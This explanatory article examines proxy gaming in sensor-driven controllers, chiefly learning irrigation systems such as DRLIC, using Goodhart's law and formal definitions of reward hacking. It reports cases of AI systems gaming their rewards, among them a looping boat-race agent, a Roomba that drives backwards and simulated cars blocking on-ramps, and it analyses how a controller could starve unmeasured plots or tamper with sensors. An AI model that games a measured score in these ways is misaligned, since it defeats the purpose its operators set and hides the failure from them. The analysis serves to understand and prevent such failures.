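# Proxy gaming in sensor-driven control: how a controller can meet its measured objective and defeat its purpose

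## How a sensor-driven controller can meet its target and miss its purpose

A sensor-driven controller is a device or program that reads instruments and uses the readings to operate valves, heaters, pumps or signals. Such controllers water orchards, heat and cool buildings, time traffic lights, dose insulin and manage car exhaust. The people who install one want an outcome, such as a healthy crop, a comfortable room or clean air. That outcome is the controller's purpose, or true objective, whether or not any instrument measures it. The controller works with a number, for instance a score for soil moisture minus a penalty for water use. This number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the purpose.

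A well-chosen proxy usually tracks its purpose. Proxy gaming occurs when a controller raises the proxy's score in a way that defeats that purpose. For example, an irrigation controller can keep the moisture reading in range and lower the water bill while most of the crop dries out. Machine learning researchers mostly call this reward hacking or specification gaming. It can happen even when every part of the system works exactly as its maker intended.

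### One turn of the control loop

*Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding, 2023) presents DRLIC, a real irrigation controller for almond trees that illustrates the parts of the loop.

The loop starts from a physical state, here the water in the soil around the roots. Field capacity is the water a soil holds after free drainage; anything beyond it goes to waste and can rot the roots. At the dry end lies the permanent wilting point, below which plants cannot draw enough moisture. A crop begins to suffer well before that, at a level that agronomists call the management allowable depletion, or the stress line for short. The full name refers to the share of the available water (the water between wilting point and field capacity) that a grower may let the crop use up before irrigating. Ding lists 30% for potatoes, 50% for tree fruit and 55% for alfalfa.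 For almonds, then, the stress line sits halfway:

stress line = wilting point + 0.5 × (field capacity − wilting point)

If a root zone holds 4 inches of water at the wilting point and 10 at field capacity (invented figures), the stress line is at 7 inches, and the controller should keep the soil water between 7 and 10 inches.

To measure soil moisture, Ding buried two probes at different depths under each tree. Software multiplies each reading by the depth of soil it represents and adds the results. The measurement channel is everything between the soil and the final number: the probe's location, the probe itself, its calibration and the software. The controller has no other way to measure the soil.

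The policy is the rule that turns readings into commands. In DRLIC it is a neural network that uses the moisture figure, the day's weather and the next day's forecast to set an amount of water for each tree. At 11 p.m. the actuators, in this case sprinkler valves, carry out the commands. The trees take up water, the sun dries the soil, and the probes measure the new state at 11 p.m. the next day.

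Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function is the formula that calculates this score. Ding's formula gives a negative reward when soil moisture leaves the target range. Inside the range, the reward is positive and shrinks as water use grows. After each trial day, the algorithm adjusts the network so that well-rewarded commands become more likely. Ding calculated that training in a live orchard, at one decision a day, would take 384 years, or some 140,000 decisions. Ding therefore trained the policy in a soil simulator calibrated on two months of readings and supplied with ten years of weather.

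In a 15-day field trial on six trees, DRLIC used 9.52% less water than a common scheme that replaces the water the soil is estimated to have lost since the last irrigation. Ding reported no harm to the trees. The trial was small and short, but it shows that a score of this kind can serve its purpose, at least where every tree has its own probes and sprinkler, as these six did.

Commercial almond orchards hold 75 to 125 trees per acre, and a sensor under each would cost too much. Growers instead divide the land into regions of similar soil and put each region's probes under one "typical tree". Elia Scudiero, who studies precision agriculture at the University of California, Riverside, told AgroSpectrum Asia, a trade outlet, that soil sensors give "only a very localized view", which growers often have to extrapolate to hundreds or even thousands of trees.

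### Ten plots and one sensor

An invented example shows what can go wrong when sensors are sparse. A field has ten plots, each with its own valve, but only one plot has a moisture sensor. On a dry evening, every plot needs water. Watering a plot brings it into the target range, and any plot left unwatered falls below the stress line. The controller scores 2 if the sensor's reading is in range and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 for each plot watered.

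| Plots watered | Points for the reading | Charge for water | Score | Healthy plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Only the sensor's plot | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| The nine without a sensor | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 9 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A field with nine dry plots earns the highest score. Any grower would rather save nine plots and lose one, but that outcome earns the lowest possible score.

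A learning controller can reach this result without ingenuity, through small changes that each raise its score. Suppose it begins by watering everything. Closing any one of the nine valves away from the sensor raises the score by 0.1, and no sensor reading offsets the gain. Closing all nine, in any order, raises the score from 1.0 to 1.9. Without the penalty for water use, every combination that includes the sensor's plot would score 2, so the healthy field and the dry one would score the same. The penalty makes the dry field score higher.

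This form of score is ordinary. Ding's reward has the same two ingredients, as does the reward in *Integrating machine learning paradigms and mixed-integer model predictive control for irrigation scheduling* (2023), where the learner receives zero for keeping root-zone moisture in a target range and is penalized for straying outside it, for using water and for the cost of irrigating. The invented ten-plot field has a loophole because its controller can command more places than it can measure. Neither of these designs has that mismatch, since both work region by region, with a moisture figure for each. In an orchard where one valve feeds every sprinkler in a region, as Ding describes, the controller cannot water the tree above the probe and skip its neighbours. Trees on unusual soil may still go short of water there, but the controller gains nothing by it.

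This is a small instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government uses them for control. In the field, the regularity is that one plot's moisture predicts the moisture of the other nine. It held because a grower watered all ten on one schedule, and a controller that sets each valve separately removes that cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example. The amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may track how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain instead.

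Controllers arrive at such results by four routes:

- A charge for water or energy makes under-delivery pay wherever the reading does not register the shortfall.
- The sensor covers only part of what matters, and the controller serves that part at the expense of the rest.
- The controller changes the reading itself, for instance by wetting the soil right at the probe, without producing the state for which the reading stands (sensor tampering).
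- The controller exploits errors in the simulator where it trained, and earns a score there that the real field would never give.

Routes can combine, and the ten-plot field needs both the charge and the partial coverage.

### Broken sensors, bad tuning and honest trade-offs

A dry field proves little by itself, because several quite different causes produce one. Four invented cases show the difference.

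The ten-plot field is an example of proxy gaming. The sensor reads correctly, the valves respond, and the score is high, but the grower would reject the result if shown the whole field.

If the probe instead fails and reports "moist" regardless of the soil's condition, the controller holds back water and the crop dries out. The score is high here too, so the two cases are easy to confuse on a dashboard, but this reading is false even for the spot where the probe sits. A handheld meter next to the probe will show the error, and a new probe will fix it. In the gamed field, the handheld meter would agree with the sensor, and a new probe in the same place would change nothing.

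A controller can also fail because it is badly tuned. Many small irrigation controllers let the user set a threshold between dry and wet, and a user may set it too dry for the crop. The controller then follows that setting, and plants suffer both near the probe and far from it. Correcting the threshold fixes the problem. Bad tuning resembles gaming because a wrong threshold is also a flaw in the target. But gaming requires the controller to pass over a harmless way of running the field because a harmful one scores better, and a controller that only follows a threshold never compares the two.

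In the last case, a drought forces a grower to give up three plots to keep seven alive, and she writes that choice into the controller's instructions. Three plots die and the score is high, but nobody is deceived because she intended this outcome. The data from an honest trade-off can be identical to the data from gaming, including every valve command. Only the intention behind the score distinguishes them, so someone has to write it down before the controller runs.

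### Why a thermostat seldom games its target

A household thermostat compares one reading with one set point and switches one heater, following a rule its maker fixed in advance. It does not calculate a score or test alternatives, so it cannot find a strange heating pattern that scores better than the intended one. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, describes a similar device for irrigation, a controller with a soil probe and an adjustable threshold. The most common type attaches to an ordinary irrigation timer and blocks watering cycles that the soil does not need. These devices can still fail. A thermostat in a sunny hallway leaves the bedrooms cold, but that failure comes from where somebody mounted it, and the thermostat does not get better at exploiting the mistake over time.

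A learning controller searches among behaviours, and with many actuators it has many behaviours to search. In the ten-plot field, a controller with a single valve for all the plots can either water everything, which scores 1.0, or water nothing, which scores 0. The higher-scoring option is the right one. If each plot has its own valve, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and the highest-scoring one waters only the sensor's plot, even though the sensor, the crop and the formula have not changed. A planning program that checked all 1,024 combinations every evening would choose the same one, so learning is not necessary for this to happen.

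*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues that even a slight error in the specification may let a very good algorithm find an intricate, unintended solution, while a poorer algorithm may miss that solution and end up closer to what the designer wanted. Amodei and colleagues compare exploitable rewards to software bugs, in that they become more likely as the agent and the strategies open to it become more complex. They add that an agent that has found an easy source of reward will tend to keep using it. They concede that these problems may not occur in relatively simple systems, or that engineers can correct them there without much harm.

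A target that worked for years under an old, thermostat-like controller is still untested when a stronger optimiser replaces that controller. The target may have worked because the old controller could do too little to game it.

### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary comes mainly from research on artificial agents in games and simulations. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed "reward hacking" as one of five AI safety problems, using the example of a hypothetical cleaning robot that closes its eyes because it is rewarded for not seeing any mess. That December, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three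 targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, and never finished the race, but scored on average 20% more than human players. Clark and Amodei attributed the problem to the common practice of using "imperfect but easily measured proxies" when the real goal is hard to write down.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls one class of problem in its set of small test environments "reward gaming". In one environment, a garden, an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. Each environment also has a second score, hidden from the agent, that records whether the agent behaved as the designers wanted. The last column of the ten-plot table serves the same purpose.

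The term "specification gaming" took hold through a public spreadsheet of misbehaving programs. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, created it in April 2018 by merging several scattered collections, and anyone could submit more examples through a form. The list grew from about 30 examples to about 60 by April 2020, when she and her DeepMind colleagues defined the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The entries mostly involve games, simulated robots and evolved programs, and many began as anecdotes. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) have since assembled 26 accounts from across machine learning and set out to verify them. The scientists involved recounted 16 of these first-hand for the collection.

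"Proxy gaming" covers both "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", terms that are not yet used consistently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for what it does once in use. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) treats the terms as closely related. Its toy world, much like the ten-plot field, deliberately includes a gap between proxy and purpose, so that the size of the gap is known exactly.

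Searches of the web and research preprints up to October 2026 found no documented irrigation controller that watered only the ground near its sensor. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a grower who found nine dry plots would more likely remove the controller than publish a paper about it. The closest documented case is a robot vacuum cleaner. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the public list, a hobbyist connected a neural network to his Roomba, rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers on the back. The only source is the owner's Twitter post, but the case involved a physical device whose sensors measured only part of what he cared about.

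## Choosing what to measure, and judging whether it can bear being optimised

The Roomba's owner chose what his robot would measure before it started learning. A grower likewise chooses what to measure in a field, where to put the probe and which number to turn into a reward.

### From the harvest to an electrical signal

A harvest depends partly on the plants' water stress, which depends on the water in the root zone. A probe samples that water at one spot and produces a signal, which software converts into a moisture figure. A designer can base the reward on any quantity in this chain. Rewards nearer the harvest are closer to the purpose but arrive later. An insulin pump has a similar chain, which runs from long-term health to blood sugar, then to the sugar in the fluid under the skin, and then to an electric current.

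Less water stress does not always mean a better harvest. Plants with ample water can still fail because of pests or hail, neither of which a moisture probe detects. Some stress may also be what the grower wants. Saikai, Peake and Chenu (2023) point out in *Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback* that where water is rationed, a farm often earns more by under-watering a large area than by fully watering a small one.

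The same amount of water in the root zone can also be enough for a plant at one growth stage and too little at another. In 2025, researchers used a simulation of maize to search for the best moisture levels at which to start irrigating. They arrived at about 24% of the available water when the seedlings emerged, 38% at full leaf cover and 50% as the leaves aged. A single threshold for the whole season would be wrong for part of it. Location matters too. According to *Root Zone Sensors for Irrigation Management in Intensive Agriculture*, greenhouse plants near side windows or heating systems lose much more water than their neighbours, so their soil dries faster.

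Next, the common capacitance probe senses only 0.3 to 1 litre of soil, while a tree's roots draw on far more. Finally, the probe measures permittivity, which rises with water content because water responds to an electric field much more strongly than dry soil does. Salt, temperature and soil texture also affect the signal.

### Where to put the probes, and how many

The most detailed evidence on these last two links comes from an apple orchard in north-eastern Spain, where Domínguez-Niño, Oliver-Manera and colleagues (2020) followed 57 probes through two irrigation seasons for *Analysis of the Variability in Soil Moisture Measurements by Capacitance Sensors*. They buried the probes under a dripper, midway between two drippers, at the edge of the wet soil and, in one plot, outside it, at depths of 15, 30 and 60 cm. They estimated how much each source of error contributes to the disagreement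 between probes. In the table, one point is 1% of the soil's volume.

| Source of disagreement | Typical size, in points |
|---|---|
| Converting the probe's signal into permittivity | 0.6 |
| Converting permittivity into moisture for that soil | 1.4 |
| Soil temperature | up to 0.8 |
| Same depth and position, different dripper | 2.1–5.0 |
| Different positions around a dripper | 4.8–9.1 |

Matching probes disagreed by more than calibration and temperature can explain. Domínguez-Niño and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in the size and shape of the wet patch under each dripper. The patch's centre lay on average 14 cm to one side. At 15 cm under the dripper, matching probes differed by 5.0 percentage points, while soil moisture there typically varied by only 2.7 points in a day. A rule such as "keep the reading above 25%" would therefore give two identical trees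 quite different amounts of water.

Better calibration would only partly help. When the researchers recalibrated one plot's probes for the orchard's own soil, the readings as a group moved closer to a simulation of the soil water, but the scatter among them remained. Calibration does help a probe measure the moisture around it. *Soil-Specific Calibration and Integration of Low-Cost Capacitive Soil Moisture Sensors* reports that cheap probes, once calibrated for their soil, came within about half a point of 27 soil samples from the field. So a grower can measure the moisture at the probe quite precisely and still know little about the tree.

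One remedy is to compare each probe's readings with its own history. In *Automatic Irrigation Scheduling on a Hedgerow Olive Orchard*, the control software gives each probe its own wet and dry reference values and revises them as conditions change. Domínguez-Niño and colleagues likewise advise growers with drip irrigation to follow each probe's trend and distrust its absolute values.

Depth and position also determine which past events a probe registers. Probes at 15 cm agreed least with one another, and those at 60 cm barely responded to irrigation. The best depth was 30 cm, where the roots were most active. When the researchers cut the water for several days in June 2018, probes under the dripper and midway between drippers all registered the shortage. Once full watering resumed, readings under the dripper could recover almost the same day, but the midway readings took longer because they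 reflected several days of watering. A controller scored only on probes under the dripper could run a deficit all week and hide it with one good watering. The researchers recommend placing probes in both positions at 30 cm.

The time of the reading also matters, because the soil near the dripper stayed wet overnight after afternoon irrigation but was near its driest by night after morning irrigation. A controller that chooses when to water could therefore improve a fixed 11 p.m. reading by watering in the afternoon, without improving the day's supply. Domínguez-Niño and colleagues use the driest reading of each day, which is much less sensitive to timing than the daily average.

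Other field teams take steps to keep the ground around a probe typical of the field. For *Web-Based System for the Remote Monitoring and Management of Precision Irrigation*, researchers in an Argentine olive orchard dug ten pits to find the roots, which were mostly densest in the top 30 cm. Every 20 days they took soil samples at probe depth and recalibrated where necessary. In *Soil Water Sensor Performance and Corrections with Multiple Installation Orientations and Depths*, researchers sowed maize by hand above their probes and thinned it to match the surrounding crop, so that it would draw a similar amount of water.

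*Recent Developments in Wireless Soil Moisture Sensing to Support Scientific Research* cites a recommendation of at least three stations, each with probes at several depths, in every uniform irrigation sector. Adding more stations brings diminishing returns. *Optimal Deployment of WSN Nodes for Crop Monitoring Based on Geostatistical Interpolations* compares measurements at 289 points, half a metre apart, with maps drawn from fewer stations. The average error was 5.12% with four stations, 2.99% with 64 and 3.4% with 121.

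These figures describe how well probes map a field when nobody is manipulating it to produce good readings. Four stations may map a field adequately when one valve waters all of it. But if a controller can water 20 zones separately, 16 of them have no reading of their own, and they may no longer behave like their neighbours, as the map assumes.

### Rewarding moisture or rewarding the harvest

A designer could avoid most of this chain by rewarding the harvest itself. In the ten-plot field, suppose each healthy plot earns one point at harvest and watering a plot still deducts 0.1. Watering everything then scores 9.0, and watering only the sensor's plot scores 0.9. The controller no longer gains by neglecting the nine plots the sensor misses, because the harvest includes them.

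Saikai and colleagues built such a reward for wheat in Queensland, Australia, using the crop simulator APSIM. Their controller chose one of five amounts of water each day, from 0 to 40 mm. The reward subtracted the cost of the water each day and added the crop's revenue at the end of the season. After training on weather from 1981 to 2010, the controller earned more than a conventional rule in every year from 2011 to 2020, by up to 17%.

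The 2025 maize simulation used AquaCrop, a crop model from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, with weather from Champion, Nebraska. Each day the controller applied either 25 mm of water or none. The reward subtracted a penalty for irrigation and, at the end of the season, added the yield raised to the fourth power. The exponent magnifies small differences. A yield of 13.8 tonnes per hectare is 2% higher than one of 13.5, but its fourth power is 9% higher.

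The learned policy used 29% less water than a well-tuned moisture threshold (180 mm instead of 255) and made 9% more profit ($577 per hectare instead of $529), with a yield about 1% lower. At the study's prices, it saved about $75 of water per hectare and lost about $27 of maize. The study assumed that water cost a dollar per millimetre. At less than about 36 cents, the threshold rule would have earned more. The 9% gain also comes from the best of five versions saved during training. A version with a third more training beat the threshold by less than 2%.

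Both results come from simulations, so the harvests are calculated rather than measured. In the maize trial, a policy that watered at random produced the highest yield, 14.02 tonnes per hectare, by applying 1,640 mm of water. A reward based on yield alone would therefore have favoured overwatering. The researchers suspect that AquaCrop understates the harm from waterlogging and from nutrients washing out of the soil.

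The main drawback of rewarding the harvest is delay. With five choices a day for 150 days, Saikai and colleagues count about 10¹⁰⁵ possible watering sequences, and each season gives only one revenue figure to judge a sequence by. Their learning algorithm credits every decision with all the reward that follows it, so a pointless watering on day 30 gets credit for a good harvest caused by rain on day 60. Such errors average out only over many seasons. The best maize policy needed 1.5 million simulated days, or about 10,000 seasons. No orchard can supply that many, so in practice a designer who rewards the harvest has to use a simulator.

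Saikai and colleagues reject using the simulator's running estimate of final yield as the reward, because such estimates are unreliable in real fields, especially early in the season. A moisture reward gives feedback every day and can expose a stuck valve within a day or two, whereas the harvest reveals the fault only after the crop is lost. A grower can use moisture for daily control and weigh the harvest each year to check that moisture is still a good proxy for what they want.

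### The process engineer's method

Chemical engineers faced a similar choice long before learning controllers. A refinery has hundreds of possible measurements, and its operators want to keep the plant close to its most profitable state by holding a few of them steady. Sigurd Skogestad, a process engineer, developed a systematic way to choose which ones, called self-optimising control.

The method starts from an economic cost that depends on the plant's settings and on disturbances, such as the weather or the quality of the raw material. For each disturbance there is a lowest achievable cost. The engineer takes a candidate variable, supposes that the plant holds it at a fixed value, and works out the loss:

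loss = cost with the variable held constant − lowest achievable cost

*Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (2026) lists the two usual summaries of loss, worst-case and average, both of which account for measurement noise. The best candidate has a small loss across all expected disturbances. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a candidate more generally as a function of the measurements, which could be a weighted combination of several probes rather than a single reading.

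In an invented irrigation example, a crop loses 4, 6 or 8 mm of water a day, each on a third of days. The grower's daily cost in dollars is the square of the difference in mm between the water supplied and the water lost, so the lowest achievable cost is zero. The grower can either use a timer that supplies 6 mm every day or water just enough to keep a probe's reading constant, which replaces what the crop lost, give or take the probe's error.

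| What stays constant | Worst-case loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Water supplied, at 6 mm | $4 | $2.67 |
| Reading at 30 cm, off by 1 mm either way | $1 | $1 |
| Reading at 15 cm, off by 2 mm either way | $4 | $4 |

The deeper probe does best, and the shallow probe does worse than a timer with no sensor. The method thus weighs how well a reading responds to the weather against how noisy it is, based on their effect on the purpose, provided that the cost formula captures that purpose.

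The method stops helping in two situations here. *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* analyses only steady operation, so its analysis cannot detect a controller that times its watering to suit an 11 p.m. reading. The method also tests a variable against outside disturbances and assumes that the controller only holds that variable steady. That is enough when one valve waters all ten plots. With ten valves, the same steady reading is compatible with 512 settings of the other nine, and the water charge pushes the controller towards the driest. Skogestad's procedure addresses this by requiring as many held variables as there are free valves, which in this field means a probe in every plot.

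### Which proxies an optimiser can exploit

A definition from machine learning tests a proxy against the controller's own choices. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the average total reward that a policy earns under the proxy with the total it earns under the true reward, the formula that would score the purpose itself. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

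proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The proxy in the ten-plot field is hackable because watering only the sensor's plot scores higher than watering every plot but saves fewer plots. With a single valve for the whole field, a policy that scores higher is always better for the crop too, so the same proxy is unhackable.

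The definition can also show how many probes are enough. Suppose each probe in the target range earns one point and watering doesn't affect the score directly. The grower can then leave one plot without a probe, but not two. With two unmeasured plots, watering only those two scores 0 and saves two plots, while watering one measured plot scores 1 and saves one. With one unmeasured plot, a higher score never means fewer plots saved. Skalse and colleagues give an equivalent example of a robot cleaning three equally important rooms, whose reward can omit one room but not two. If the score also loses 0.1 points for each plot watered, even one unmeasured plot is too many, because skipping it raises the score from 8.0 to 8.1 and the plot dries out.

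So far the controller has watered each plot either every evening or never. A stochastic policy can choose at random, for example by watering a plot on half of all evenings. Allowing such policies makes the nine-probe field hackable even when water is free. Watering only one measured plot, half the time, scores 0.5 and keeps half a plot healthy on average. Watering only the unmeasured plot every evening scores 0 but keeps a whole plot healthy.

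Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a controller may use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. An average total reward is a weighted sum of how often the controller takes each action in each situation. Because probabilities can change by tiny amounts, a policy can take some actions slightly less often and others slightly more often. If the proxy and the true reward put different relative weights on those actions, some such change raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum, or among policies that are almost free of randomness.

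Skalse and colleagues show, however, that a useful unhackable proxy always exists when the controller chooses from a finite list of policies, though it may ignore some distinctions that the true reward makes. A controller that picks from six irrigation programmes written by an agronomist is therefore much easier to vouch for than one that sets ten valves freely.

The test is strict, as its inventors acknowledge. It treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster and ignores how likely training is to find the harmful policy. For example, the original ten-plot score is hackable even without its water charge, because watering only the sensor's plot scores higher than watering only the other nine. But without the charge, the controller gains nothing by closing those nine valves. A proxy that passes the test can't be gamed, but almost every practical proxy fails it, and failing shows only that gaming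 is possible.

### When a good correlation stops being evidence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that standard too restrictive to be useful. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the purpose under some familiar pattern of behaviour, which the paper calls the base policy. For traffic, this might be ordinary human driving, and for a field, the grower's old schedule. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

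In the ten-plot example, the correlation between score and health depends heavily on the base policy. Suppose the old system has one valve for the whole field, and the grower opens it on nine dry evenings out of ten and forgets on the tenth. The field scores 1.0 with all ten plots healthy when the grower opens the valve, and 0 with none healthy when the grower forgets. Score and health then have a correlation of exactly 1, and the proxy would look flawless in the grower's records.

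Suppose each plot now has its own valve. If the valves opened at random, independently and each on half of all evenings, the correlation between the score and the number of healthy plots would fall to 0.16. Without the water charge it would be 0.32, because the probe measures only one plot in ten. A controller that learns will soon always water the sensor's plot. Each additional healthy plot then lowers the score by 0.1 points, so the correlation is −1. The trained controller keeps one plot healthy, compared with an average of nine under the forgetful grower, so by this definition it is reward hacking.

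A proxy's correlation with the goal in past records is evidence only about the behaviour in those records. In a traffic example from Laidlaw and colleagues, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times while people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained in simulation to raise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never arrived.

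Under this definition, whether a controller passes depends on the base policy it is compared with. If the grower had watered only one evening in twenty, the field would have averaged 0.5 healthy plots, and the controller that saves one plot would count as an improvement. A designer should therefore choose a base policy that the grower would be content to keep. Even then, a controller can pass while missing most of the benefit that better control could achieve, as long as it does no worse than the base policy.

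### Four ways a measure comes apart from its purpose

Neither definition explains why a proxy fails, and the remedy depends on the reason. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, each with a counterpart in sensor-driven control. The cases and remedies in this table are illustrations.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Sensor case | Remedy to try first |
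|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks lucky errors | The wettest-looking plot has a probe that reads high | Repeat the measurement |
| Extremal | The controller leaves the range where the measure was valid | More moisture helps until the soil passes field capacity | Reward a range, and check the probe across it |
| Causal | The controller's own action breaks the link | Separate valves keep only the sensor's plot wet | Measure everything that the controller can change separately |
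| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the measure | A contractor paid by the reading waters the probe | Check with instruments outside the contractor's control |

Regressional error can occur without misconduct. If twenty plots are equally moist and their probes have random errors of about 3 points, the highest reading will on average be 5.6 points too high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this kind of error as the easiest to correct, because someone who knows its size can adjust for it.

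Whether a measure can safely be optimised depends on its errors being mostly moderate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the error follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, selecting heavily for high scores does little harm. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal itself, a higher score among the top scores predicts a worse result. A probe that sometimes sticks at its maximum can make such extreme errors, so the best reading on the farm may come from a broken probe.

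Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate extremal failure with a wind gauge. The gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the usual relation between measured wind and damage fails when the damage is greatest. This fault doesn't show up in ordinary operation, because the gauge is accurate in normal winds. A moisture probe calibrated only in fairly dry soil may mislead in the same way after heavy irrigation.

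The ten-plot field is one of the causal failures. The learning controller acts only on the plot with the sensor, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call metric manipulation, because it sets the measure without affecting what the measure stood for. A controller that wets only the soil touching the probe is a more extreme case, because it doesn't save even that plot.

Researchers differ on whether such a controller is also an adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the adversarial category for cases with a second party, such as the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the term to the trained policy itself when it actively manipulates the proxy. The distinction between regressional and causal failure matters more to the grower, because three more probes in the sensor's plot would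 average out random error but leave the other nine plots just as dry.

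## Adding an energy or water cost to the sensor reading

In the ten-plot field, the penalty for water use makes the dry field score higher than the healthy one. Designers can seldom leave such a penalty out, because saving water or energy is often why somebody buys the controller. Ding puts the cost of irrigating one almond tree at $11.30 a month, so DRLIC's saving of 9.52% would be worth about $108 an acre each month. But combining a sensor reading with a penalty in one score determines how much soil dryness the controller will accept to save a given amount of water. If the penalty is too large, the controller scores best by neglecting the crop.

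### What DRLIC's field trial measured

Ding published DRLIC's reward formula with all its weights, so anyone can check how a controller that ran on real trees weighed water use against soil moisture. In the field trial, DRLIC, a weather-based scheme that replaces estimated water losses, and a threshold rule that used soil probes each watered two of the six trees. DRLIC used 3.79% less water than the threshold rule, a smaller saving than it made against the weather-based scheme. With only two trees per controller, differences between the trees could explain part of the saving. The soil under the weather-based pair was well above field capacity when the trial began. A simulation of a whole season gave similar savings, 10.21% against the weather-based scheme and 3.93% against the threshold rule.

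Ding's finding of no harm means that soil moisture under DRLIC's two trees stayed above the stress line, whereas under the threshold rule moisture fell below the line on four days. The readings came from the same probes that guided the controller, so a probe that read too high would have caused errors in both the controller's decisions and the health check. Ding reports no measurements of the trees themselves, such as growth or yield.

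### A price that rises at the stress line

Ding writes the formula as a cost, which training minimises. The soil water on the evening after each irrigation determines which of three sets of charges applies:

| Soil water the next evening | Charge per inch outside the range | Charge per inch of water applied |
|---|---|---|
| Above field capacity (7.08 inches) | 3 | 8 |
| In the healthy range | none | 3 |
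| Below the stress line (4.72 inches) | 10 | 1 |

Each row makes sense on its own. In wet soil, more irrigation is wasted, so the penalty per unit of water is high. In dry soil, the tree's health matters most, so the water penalty is low and the penalty for the shortfall is heavy. The water penalty rises from 3 to 8 at field capacity, which discourages overwatering. The problem is at the stress line, where it rises from 1 to 3 as the soil becomes healthy. The higher rate applies to all the water applied that day, so crossing the line triples the day's water penalty.

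To see the effect, suppose that without irrigation the soil under tree 1 would be 0.10 inch below the stress line the next evening. Ding's fitted soil model has one inch of irrigation raising that tree's soil water by 0.288 inch, so reaching the line takes 0.10 ÷ 0.288 = 0.347 inch. The controller then has three main options:

- applying nothing costs 10 × 0.10 = 1.00;
- applying slightly less than 0.347 inch, so that the soil stays just below the line, costs about 1 × 0.347 = 0.35;
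- applying slightly more, so that the soil ends just above the line, costs about 3 × 0.347 = 1.04.

Stopping just short of the healthy range has the lowest cost. When only one day is counted, even leaving the tree unwatered costs less than bringing it into the range. Tree 2 uses water somewhat more efficiently, gaining 0.325 inch for each inch applied. Its cost is 1.00 if it is left unwatered, 0.31 if watering stops just short of the range, and 0.92 if it is brought into the range. Bringing Tree 2 into the range is therefore better than not watering it, but stopping just short still has the lowest cost.

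The problem remains even for a learning controller, which plans more than one day ahead. In dry weather, with a daily loss of 0.16 inch (the middle of the range Ding gives for an orchard), keeping tree 1 at the line takes about 0.49 inch of irrigation a day. The daily cost would be about 0.5 if the controller held the soil just below the line and about 1.5 if it held the soil just above.

This is a calculation from the printed formula, and nobody has reported DRLIC behaving this way. In the field trial, its trees stayed close to the line but above it. One possible reason is that the code differs from the printed formula. Ding's text describes a positive reward for soil in the healthy range, but the printed formula never gives more than zero. A fixed bonus for healthy soil would remove the incentive if it exceeded twice the water applied, or about 0.69 in the example for tree 1. Another possible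 reason is DRLIC's safety check, which hands control to the weather-based scheme when it predicts the soil will become too dry.

In the season-long simulation, soil moisture fell below the threshold on 21 days without this check and on none with it. Ding attributes those days to weather unlike that in the training data. The step in the water cost would also push soil moisture below the threshold, and the published results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

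Soil slightly below the stress line does a tree little harm, but a controller that aims for the line, from above or below, has no margin if the probes read too high. The probes' stated accuracy is ±3%. If that means three percentage points of soil volume, the error can reach 0.7 inch of water over a root zone about two feet deep. If both of a tree's probes read too high by that much, soil that appears to be at the line is actually 30% of the way from the line to the wilting point.

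The journal version, which Ding published with Wan Du in 2024, has the same formula and weights. It adds that the valves open in steps of 15 minutes, each delivering 0.27 inch, so the controller cannot apply exactly 0.347 inch. If the charge applies to the water delivered, the lowest penalty is 0.49, for one step, which still leaves tree 1 about 0.02 inch short of the healthy range. Two steps bring the soil into that range but raise the penalty to 1.62.

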